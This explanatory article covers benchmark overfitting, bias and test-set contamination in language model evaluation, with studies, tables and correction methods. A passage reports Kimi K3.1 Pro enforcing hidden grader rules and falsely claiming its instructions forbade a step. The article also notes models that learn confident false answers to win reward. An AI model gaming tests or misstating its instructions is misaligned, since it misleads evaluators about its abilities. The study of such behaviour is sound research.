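# Benchmark overfitting and biased benchmarks in the evaluation of language models

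## What is benchmark overfitting, and how does it differ from benchmark bias?

Benchmark overfitting is improvement on a benchmark that does not carry over to new questions testing the same ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with rules for marking the answers and combining the marks into a score, that researchers use to compare language models. A benchmark is biased when its questions or marking systematically favour something other than the ability it was designed to measure. The two faults often occur together, but testing models on new questions of the same kind reveals only overfitting.

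Testing on shared, unseen data became the norm in the field in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded many ambitious promises about artificial intelligence and wanted to know whether they had been met. Benchmark scores now have much greater consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), researchers at the European Commission, reviewed about 100 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*. They note that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

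### How a benchmark works

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. One item in OpenBookQA, a benchmark of elementary science, is a multiple-choice question about where fog is most likely, with a marsh, a tundra, the plains and a desert as the options. The grader is whatever marks the answer. In this case it is an answer key that lists the marsh, so a model gets one mark for choosing the marsh and none for any other option.

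HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, needs a different kind of grader. One problem asks for a function that adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a text, so "abAB" gives 131 (65 for A plus 66 for B). A program runs the model's function on test inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. The model sees a description and a few examples but not the tests. Any function that passes the tests is marked correct, even if it doesn't resemble the reference solution.

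The score is usually the average mark over the benchmark's n items, (m₁ + … + mₙ)/n, where each mark is 1 or 0. It depends partly on the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which the model takes the test. People almost always use the score to learn about the target capability, the ability that the benchmark stands for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes GSM8K as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school mathematics word problems, and the marking rule is an exact match with the right answer.

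Developers build a model in stages, and a benchmark can affect any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers show the model example answers. Often they also let it attempt tasks and give each attempt a numerical score, called a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from an answer key, a test program or another model. Most benchmarks are public, so their items can end up in the pretraining text or the post-training tasks. A reward can also go wrong when no benchmark is involved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that learn to write long, confident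 answers that earn a high reward but are false.

### Two different failures

Drawing a conclusion about a model's capability from its benchmark score takes two inferences. The first is from the model's performance on the benchmark's items to its performance on other items of the same kind. The second is from its performance on that kind of item to the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

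For the first step, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions. The items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. Overfitting breaks the first condition, because a model is no longer independent of the items once it has trained on them or a developer has picked it for doing well on them. If there are too few items, chance can noticeably change the score. On a test of 100 items, a model that would get 70% right in the long run will often score four or five points above or below that. The conditions are not strictly necessary. Some dependence between model and test does little harm, though the test may have to be larger to give the same precision.

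The second step can fail even if all three conditions hold. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture, marked an answer correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would therefore earn full marks for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", while five plausible labels could earn none. Testing on new pictures would not fix this if the marking rule stayed the same.

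To see how benchmark overfitting differs from benchmark bias, suppose that a benchmark is meant to measure the ability to solve math problems with numbers of any size, and that its items come from an exam that forbids calculators.

| Model | Benchmark score | New items from the same kind of exam | Problems with numbers of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 70 |

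All three models are equally good at what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Model B shows only overfitting, and its extra 15 points would disappear on a new exam. Model C shows only bias. It is better at exam problems with tidy numbers, so it would keep its advantage on new exams of the same kind, and only a different kind of problem would reveal its weakness. Bean and colleagues make the same point about AIME, an American competition whose questions often serve as a benchmark. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so success on its questions does not predict success with larger numbers.

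The distinction between overfitting and bias depends partly on which tasks count as "the same kind". *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, but did substantially worse on a code-completion test. At least one of the two benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to coding in general. Determining whether overfitting or bias is to blame would require new repair tasks in the style of SWE-bench. Benchmarks are still useful, since the same paper finds that stronger models tend to do better on most tasks and that the difficulty is in choosing between models of similar strength.

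### The parts of a score

A rough sum helps in thinking about this:

score = target capability + benchmark-specific skill + recall of items + luck

Benchmark-specific skill includes handling the answer format, guessing what the grader rewards, or being good with tidy numbers. Recall is remembering an item or its answer from training. Luck is whatever would change with another run or another sample of items.

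The four-part sum simplifies a statistical model that Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted to results from more than 4,000 language models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They compared six structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general ability, a factor specific to the benchmark, and noise. That structure has no separate term for recall. Its general ability also rises strongly with the size of the language model and is not the target capability of any one benchmark. The four-part sum is therefore an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured its terms.

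Overfitting increases recall and benchmark-specific skill that is too narrow to work on newly written items. Bias affects scores through benchmark-specific skill that carries over to new items of the same kind but has little to do with the target capability. Luck is part of neither, but a developer who tries many versions of a model and reports the best one turns luck into score inflation, the part of a score that comes from overfitting, selection or recall.

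A single score doesn't show how much each term contributed. One model that scores 80 might get 72 points from the target capability, 5 from benchmark-specific skill and 3 from luck. Another with the same score might get 58 from the target capability, 8 from benchmark-specific skill and 14 from recall. Hardy and colleagues argue that, if their structure is right, two models can have equal scores on every benchmark in a collection and still differ in their underlying abilities.

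Further measurements help only if they suit the problem being checked. New items reveal recall, repeated runs reveal some of the luck, and quite different benchmarks for the same ability reveal benchmark-specific skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) borrows this reasoning from psychology. A confusing question or a tired respondent can distort a survey answer, but the answers to many questions share a signal that their separate errors do not. Two mathematics benchmarks should therefore agree with each other, and more closely than either agrees with a history benchmark. If all scores rise and fall together, they give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. This is a problem with language models because size affects nearly all of their scores at once.

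The sum also oversimplifies by treating recall as a fixed bonus. Suppose that a model can solve a share p of the items without recall and remembers the answers to a share r, and that the remembered items are no harder or easier than the rest. Its expected score is then p + r(1 − p), because remembering an answer only helps on items the model would otherwise get wrong. With r at 30%, a model that can solve 60% of the items scores 72%, and one that can solve 90% scores 93%. The same leak adds 12 points to the weaker model's score and 3 to the stronger one's, so a true gap of 30 points appears as 21.

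### From ordinary testing to contamination

Developers can train toward a benchmark without training on its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) describes three positions that developers can take relative to a benchmark and the evidence that identifies each. One is benchmark-targeted training, commonly called "benchmaxxing", which uses material made to resemble a benchmark without containing its test items. Another is contamination, or "benchleaking" in the paper's terms, in which the training data contains test items or their answers.

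| | Ordinary testing | Benchmark-targeted training | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the benchmark | Testing on held-out items | Training aimed at the benchmark | Test items enter the training data |
| Test items in training? | No | No, but similar material | Yes: questions, answers or hidden tests |
| Identifying evidence | The score holds on new or altered items | A high score does not carry over to new or altered items | The model reproduces test items exactly, though its input does not contain them |

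The evidence in the last row varies in strength. A lower score on new items is consistent with both benchmark-targeted training and contamination, because memorized answers don't help with new questions. Exact reproduction of test items is much stronger evidence of contamination, and Qin and colleagues found base models that wrote out whole test questions with their answers. Failure to reproduce an item proves little, because the model may have trained on a reworded version. This is called soft contamination, and a search for matching text will miss it.

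Researchers define these problems in different ways. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, defines benchmaxxing as any gain that comes from peculiarities of the benchmark instead of better transcription, whatever was in the training data. Many of the study's top-scoring systems tended to output the benchmark's transcript even where the recording contradicted it. They kept doing so with artificial speech in the voices of the benchmark's speakers, but did so less with new speakers. This is overfitting by the definitions used here, though the behaviour alone does not establish how it arose. Overfitting can arise even without special training, when developers test repeatedly on one benchmark and keep the settings that score best.

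### Goodhart's law

People discussing benchmark overfitting often cite Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The warning is sound enough, but it leaves out how much and how soon the measure degrades, which is what one needs to know about a benchmark.

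In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is a discrepancy. They show that how well M tracks G among the candidates with the highest M can vary widely. If the discrepancy and the goal are independent, the correlation between M and G over all candidates is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the spread of the discrepancy divided by the spread of the goal. A correlation of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of about 0.14.

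If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, very large errors almost never occur, and the correlation among the top candidates fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. By the paper's rough rule, the measure stays useful while the selected fraction is above exp(−1/(2ε²)), here about one candidate in 50 billion. If the discrepancy instead has a heavy tail, huge errors are rare but do occur, and selecting a fraction smaller than about ε, here the top 14%, can worsen results on the true goal.

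So the outcome depends heavily on how a benchmark's errors are distributed. Errors from luck over several hundred items roughly follow a bell curve. Errors from recalling much of the answer key are more worrying, because they are absent in most models but possibly enormous in a few. The theorems do not apply exactly, because scores cannot exceed 100%. They also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both goal and discrepancy have light tails.

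The law also lumps together different causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recalls a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant into four kinds:

- regressional, where picking the highest score also picks the luckiest;
- extremal, where the link between measure and goal breaks down at unusual values;
- causal, where pushing up the measure does nothing for the goal;
- adversarial, where somebody games the measure on purpose.

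### How benchmarks justify what they measure

Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what people take it to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applies it to machine learning, describing it as how well a dataset and its scoring represent a task, and quotes an earlier paper to the effect that no simple test for it is known. Benchmark developers therefore have to argue that their benchmarks are valid, and readers can at least check whether they try to.

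With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues checked 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3%, the items came solely from a readily available dataset, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

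These figures describe what authors wrote down, so a benchmark with no stated justification may still be a good one. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Sorting papers into its categories also took some judgement, and two people who read the same sample of 46 papers agreed moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

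In their review, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, though they think contamination has probably raised its scores over time. They object mainly to treating those scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

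## What happens to scores when test questions enter the training data?

Contamination can leave a score almost unchanged or account for most of it. The effect depends largely on how many copies of a test item the model trains on, how much other text it trains on, how long the answer is, and whether the copy is exact or reworded. Experiments from 2026 measured the effect by planting test items in training data or getting models to reproduce them.

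### How items get in

Web pages collected for pretraining can include a public benchmark's files, forum threads that discuss its questions, and solutions uploaded to code repositories. Benchmark questions can also enter during post-training. Developers buy practice tasks from vendors or generate them with a model, and tasks from either source may draw on a public benchmark. Reward training also needs tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks are a convenient source of them.

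Developers usually try to keep test items out of the training data by searching for matching runs of words. A filter lists every run of n consecutive words in the benchmark (an n-gram), where n might be 8 or 13, and deletes any training text that contains one. This catches exact copies but can miss paraphrases. One GSM8K problem, for example, is about a robe that needs "2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber". A paraphrase could describe a gown that needs two rolls of blue cloth and half as much white cloth. The sum and the answer (three) are the same, but the two phrasings share no run longer than two words. A filter strict enough to catch the paraphrase would also delete a huge amount of unrelated text.

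Reworded test questions can enter the training data unintentionally. Some data pipelines paraphrase existing text to produce more of it, and two people can independently write the same simple exercise.

### Searching by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates by meaning in the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

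Researchers computed embeddings for 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the post-training data for its instruction-following version, then examined the texts closest to each benchmark item. The data for reward training contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. Olmo 3's developers had listed ZebraLogic among their evaluation benchmarks.

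Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic scores allow a rough guess at the effect. The model scored 18% after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 32.9% after reward training. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning and suspect that the leaked puzzles caused the second. That is plausible, but reward training often improves reasoning too, and there is no version of Olmo 3 trained without the puzzles for comparison.

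The search for reworded items used a language model to judge whether two texts were equivalent. It found at least one duplicate for 77.5% of 468 competitive programming problems from CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The CodeForces figure falls to 28.4% if the model checks only the closest text for each problem instead of the closest hundred. The model also counted texts that contained only part of a problem, or a whole problem plus other material. MBPP's 100% is less alarming than it sounds, since any large collection of code will contain many versions of a beginner's exercise. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from logic trees.

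### What duplicates do to the score

To test whether duplicates of test questions affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. The researchers also tested the model on a different benchmark from the same field: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

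| Benchmark | Training material | Score before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Reworded copies | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
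| MBPP | Equivalent versions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The results differed across the three benchmarks. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised scores by almost 17 points on those problems and very little on the rest, as one would expect from recall. On MuSR, the model gained just as much on mysteries it had never seen, so recall cannot explain the improvement. It had apparently learned how MuSR's generator builds a mystery, which would still help on newly generated MuSR items but did not help on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, and in the four-part sum it counts as benchmark-specific skill.

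Training on equivalent versions of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, so the model seems to have become better at short Python problems in general. Some of the gains may also come from Claude's worked solutions, since Olmo 3 improved more on MuSR with a stronger teacher model. Training on texts that were merely close to MuSR items in embedding space barely helped.

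Half a benchmark is a very large amount of contamination, so the team ran a more realistic test. They mixed 500 reworded MuSR items, four for each of 125 mysteries, into 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 scored 42.8% on MuSR before this training and 50.0% after training on clean examples alone. With the reworded items included, it scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had seen in reworded form and 54.4% on the others. The gain on the reworded mysteries is large. The gain on the others is about the size of the chance error on 125 questions, and it did not appear when the team repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3-8B. A small number of reworded copies therefore raises scores on the items they reword, but their effect on the rest of the benchmark remains uncertain.

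Even this dose may be high for a benchmark like MuSR. The team based it on the MBPP search, where about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicated any given exercise, and beginners' programming exercises are far more common than algorithmically generated murder mysteries. However, the largest commercial models train on much more text than Olmo 3, and some of that text is deliberately paraphrased.

### Copies in pretraining

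In those experiments the duplicates came at the end of training, when little could overwrite them, but test items that enter during pretraining appear among billions or trillions of other words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pretraining contamination in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. That test set contains 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out a solution instead of choosing from a list.

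Including up to about ten copies of the test questions in the training data made little difference to how many problems the models solved. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies amount to roughly 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak of a single file would add.

The gain came entirely from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, every model's score fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies it had trained on. Reworded items did help in the Olmo 3 results. The difference is probably that Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, could already solve many of the problems, while these tiny models could solve essentially no competition mathematics and had to rely on memory.

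A more sensitive measure picks up even one copy. The measure, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reference solutions, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Researchers have found that loss usually falls with computing effort C along a curve of the form

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

where C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data and E is the irreducible error, the level that the loss approaches with unlimited computing. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated E at 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Those values correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for each correct token. With a single copy, almost all the models already had a loss below 3.594. On the fitted curve, no amount of computing on clean text could have achieved that.

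The "more than infinite" advantage should not be taken too literally, because it is extrapolated from five small model sizes and concerns the probability of a particular solution text. One copy did not make the models noticeably better at producing correct answers.

### Why the effect fades

Earlier work had suggested that models forget contaminated items. In 2025 Bordt and colleagues found, with seven multiple-choice benchmarks, that the effect of contamination shrinks when a model continues training on fresh data. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same for written solutions. They extended training to as much as 16 times the usual amount for a model of a given size, adding only new text. The extra training lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The number of copies of the test questions at which more training began to raise the loss fell from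 32 for the smallest model to one for a model with 93 million parameters.

Training on MATH's separate practice problems similarly reduced the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of it and increased the loss for those that had seen more. A test with altered problems showed that the contaminated models were learning some mathematics, but they were forgetting memorized solutions faster. A drop in test score after such training can therefore be a sign that the earlier score depended on memorized solutions.

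Long answers are harder to recite because one wrong token can derail the rest. Suppose that a model gives each correct token a probability of 99% and picks its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. It then has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution (0.99^100) and a 2% chance of reproducing one of 400 tokens. The true pattern is a little kinder to long answers, because a model becomes surer of a memorized text as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t roughly follows E + A × t^(−α), with E, A and α now fitted to a single model. Adding this up over a solution of T tokens gives its chance of survival:

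P(T) ≈ exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

If E is clearly above zero, the model's chance of reciting a solution correctly shrinks exponentially with the solution's length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still tends to zero. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the model's certainty grows quickly enough that the chance levels off at exp[−A/(α − 1)], so it can recite a solution of any length with a fair chance of success.

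Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, matters for the same reason. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies of the test set, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

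Longer answers and higher sampling temperatures offer little protection on a multiple-choice test, where the answer may be a single letter. A model that can solve a problem may recover from an odd choice of word, unlike a small model reciting from memory. Applying the exact thresholds to today's much larger models would be risky.

### Making models recite the test

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for contamination in what a model writes. Researchers commonly test a base model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a question, a method called few-shot prompting, and cutting off the output after the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues let the model keep writing past the answer. A base model will then usually make up more questions in the same format, but some of the four models they tested wrote out real items from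 the benchmark instead.

An output counted as a match only if it reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, with differences allowed only in capitalization and spacing. Text already in the input did not count. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in the order of the test set, including the misspelling "examble". After one OpenBookQA question, it produced 15 more, 14 of which matched completely. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test set itself.

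| Share of items recited in full | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
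| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A match is weaker evidence on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun or blank refers to. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can work out the other. All four models produced matches for between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including the two with few matches elsewhere.

The strict rule also misses a lot of contamination. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the listed solution. The rule would not count reworded copies either, so a zero in the table is weak evidence that the questions were not in the training data.

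### What remains after removing the leaked items

To estimate how much leaks raise a score, Qin and colleagues ran the 20 benchmarks as usual, then marked every recited item wrong while keeping the total number of items the same.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | Original | Recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
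| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the adjusted score is deliberately harsh, because it counts every leaked question as wrong even though the model might have solved some of them anyway. If a share r of the questions leaked, and the model's correct answers to the other questions make up a share A of the whole test, then its score without the leaks would be between A, which is the adjusted score, and A + r. On GSM8K, ERNIE's range is about 17% to 97%, so we can infer very little about its arithmetic.

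ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not recite, A/(1 − r), is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published figures.

| | ERNIE, original | ERNIE, adjusted | ERNIE, items not recited | DeepSeek, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (only 6 items) | 76.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 84.2 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 50.9 |
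| MMLU | 86.9 | 80.6 | 87 | 81.1 |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the questions it recited and 50% of the others. This suggests that its overall score was inflated by about nine points, enough to erase its lead over DeepSeek. On GSM8K, the estimated inflation is about five points. ERNIE's original lead is therefore unreliable, but the evidence for ranking it last is also weak. These estimates assume that the recited and unrecited questions are equally hard. If ERNIE also memorized questions it didn't recite, its score without leaked questions could be even lower than the adjusted score.

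### Rules from hidden tests

Contamination can also involve the tests used for grading. In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent carries out tasks through a computer's command line, and a program checks the result with tests hidden from the agent. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (November 2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot stated rules found only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. According to Qin and colleagues, it did so in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

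Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A language model acting as judge found hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, and in K3's on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. Prompting for a list encourages a model to make things up, which may explain some of K3's six. A model can also guess some rules. On a task to write a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks also give standard ranges.

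Guessing is a much weaker explanation when a model keeps following a rule after the task has changed. In another case, K3.1 Pro considered making an extra correction to a measurement but left it out, saying that its instructions forbade it, even though it had a doubt about the physics. The instructions contained no such ban, and the hidden test accepted the result.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of K3, so the model probably learned the rules during post-training. It could have done so without reading the test files. If Moonshot used these tasks or close copies in reward training, the model could have learned the rules by trial and error, because attempts that broke them would have earned no reward. The behaviour alone does not show whether the model learned the rules this way or from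 the test files.

### Planting items in order to correct scores

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between marking leaked items wrong, which corrects too much, and ignoring them, which corrects too little. The model's developer "spikes" the training data by inserting some randomly chosen test items a known number of times and keeping others out. These known cases then show what memorization looks like in that model.

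A typical sign is that the model finds an item's text unusually predictable. With the spiked items, one can fit a curve that turns this signal into a probability cᵢ that item i leaked. A second predictor, based on how another language model does on the same item, estimates the probability qᵢ that the model would have got it right without a leak. The corrected score is the average over all items of

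cᵢqᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. A correct answer to an item with a 90% chance of having leaked and a 40% chance of being solved unaided counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. A simpler correction leaves out the second predictor and gives less weight to items that probably leaked.

Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs that differ only in whether the training data included test items. They treated the score of the model trained without those items as the correct score. Each simulated test had 500 items, 30% of which had leaked. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in points.

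| Leaked items | No correction | Less weight on likely leaks | Both predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium items, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction removes most of the error when the training data contains many copies of randomly chosen test items. With a single copy, it doesn't help because the signal hardly distinguishes leaked items from clean ones, but the inflation is also small. When leaks depend on difficulty, the correction can make the score less accurate. If only easy items leaked, the model would have got them right anyway, so the score has almost no error until the correction adds about 11 points. A developer who doesn't know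 which items leaked may not know whether correcting the score will improve it.

With spiking, ten planted items are enough to fit the first predictor, though the second needs several hundred clean items. Planted Wikipedia passages often work nearly as well as test items, so a developer could prepare for benchmarks that do not exist yet. But the simulations cover only exact copies, and reworded items like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data may leave a much weaker trace. A developer who deliberately trains on a test also has little reason to plant the material needed to correct the score.

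## Can scores be inflated without training on the test questions?

Training a model to do well on a particular benchmark can raise its score without using any of the test questions, and filters that search for copied questions do not catch this. Whether the gain counts as inflation depends on what the model learned, and researchers disagree about how much of this training is legitimate.

### How targeted training works

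Some benchmarks, such as GSM8K, come with a training split, a separate set of practice items that developers are free to use. A developer who wants a higher GSM8K score can have a strong model write thousands more items like these, with new stories and numbers, along with worked solutions. The developer drops solutions whose answers look unreliable, for instance because repeated attempts disagree, and removes anything that shares long runs of words with the test set. The developer then fine-tunes the model being tested (gives it a short round of further training) on the rest and runs GSM8K again.

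One of the new problems might be about a baker who uses 6 sacks of flour and a third as much sugar. The numbers and the answer differ from those in the test problem about the robe, so it is not a paraphrase, but the solution has the same two steps: take a fraction of one quantity, then add the two quantities.

Targeting can also begin in pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) collects examples from developers' own reports. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data to the pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of the pretraining text to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of texts by testing trial versions on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method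 that doesn't require anyone to write practice questions. The method ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the top 10%, and uses the classifier to select about a tenth of the whole collection.

### What the model may learn

The shallowest gain comes from learning to handle the answer format. A base model trained on few multiple-choice questions may have learned an answer but still fail to give the right letter, and small models tend to pick option A regardless of the question. Training on other multiple-choice questions can fix these problems without adding any knowledge.

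A model may also learn a narrow method that works on the benchmark and not much else. For example, the wording of multiple-choice options can give away the answer. shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* describes training a simple classifier on the options alone, without the questions, to measure the extent of such shortcuts in popular benchmarks. At least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, which is supposed to test image understanding, can be answered without the image. A language model trained on similar questions could learn the same shortcuts.

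Practice may instead build a more general skill. *FLAMES*, a comparison of ten strategies for generating mathematics problems, found that problems based on GSM8K and MATH can also raise scores on harder, competition-level benchmarks. Ideally, practice would transfer in this way, but competition problems still have a lot in common with the practice material, such as short answers that a program can check.

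Only the wider skill belongs to the target capability, but the benchmark score goes up in every case, so separating them takes an experiment.

### The newer models' advantage

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, since developers' reports began to mention targeted practices at about that time. Newer models also tend to use more computing, so the comparison had to allow for it. The team estimated each model's pretraining computation as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, C is about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted

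A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, c marks the amount of computing at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing.

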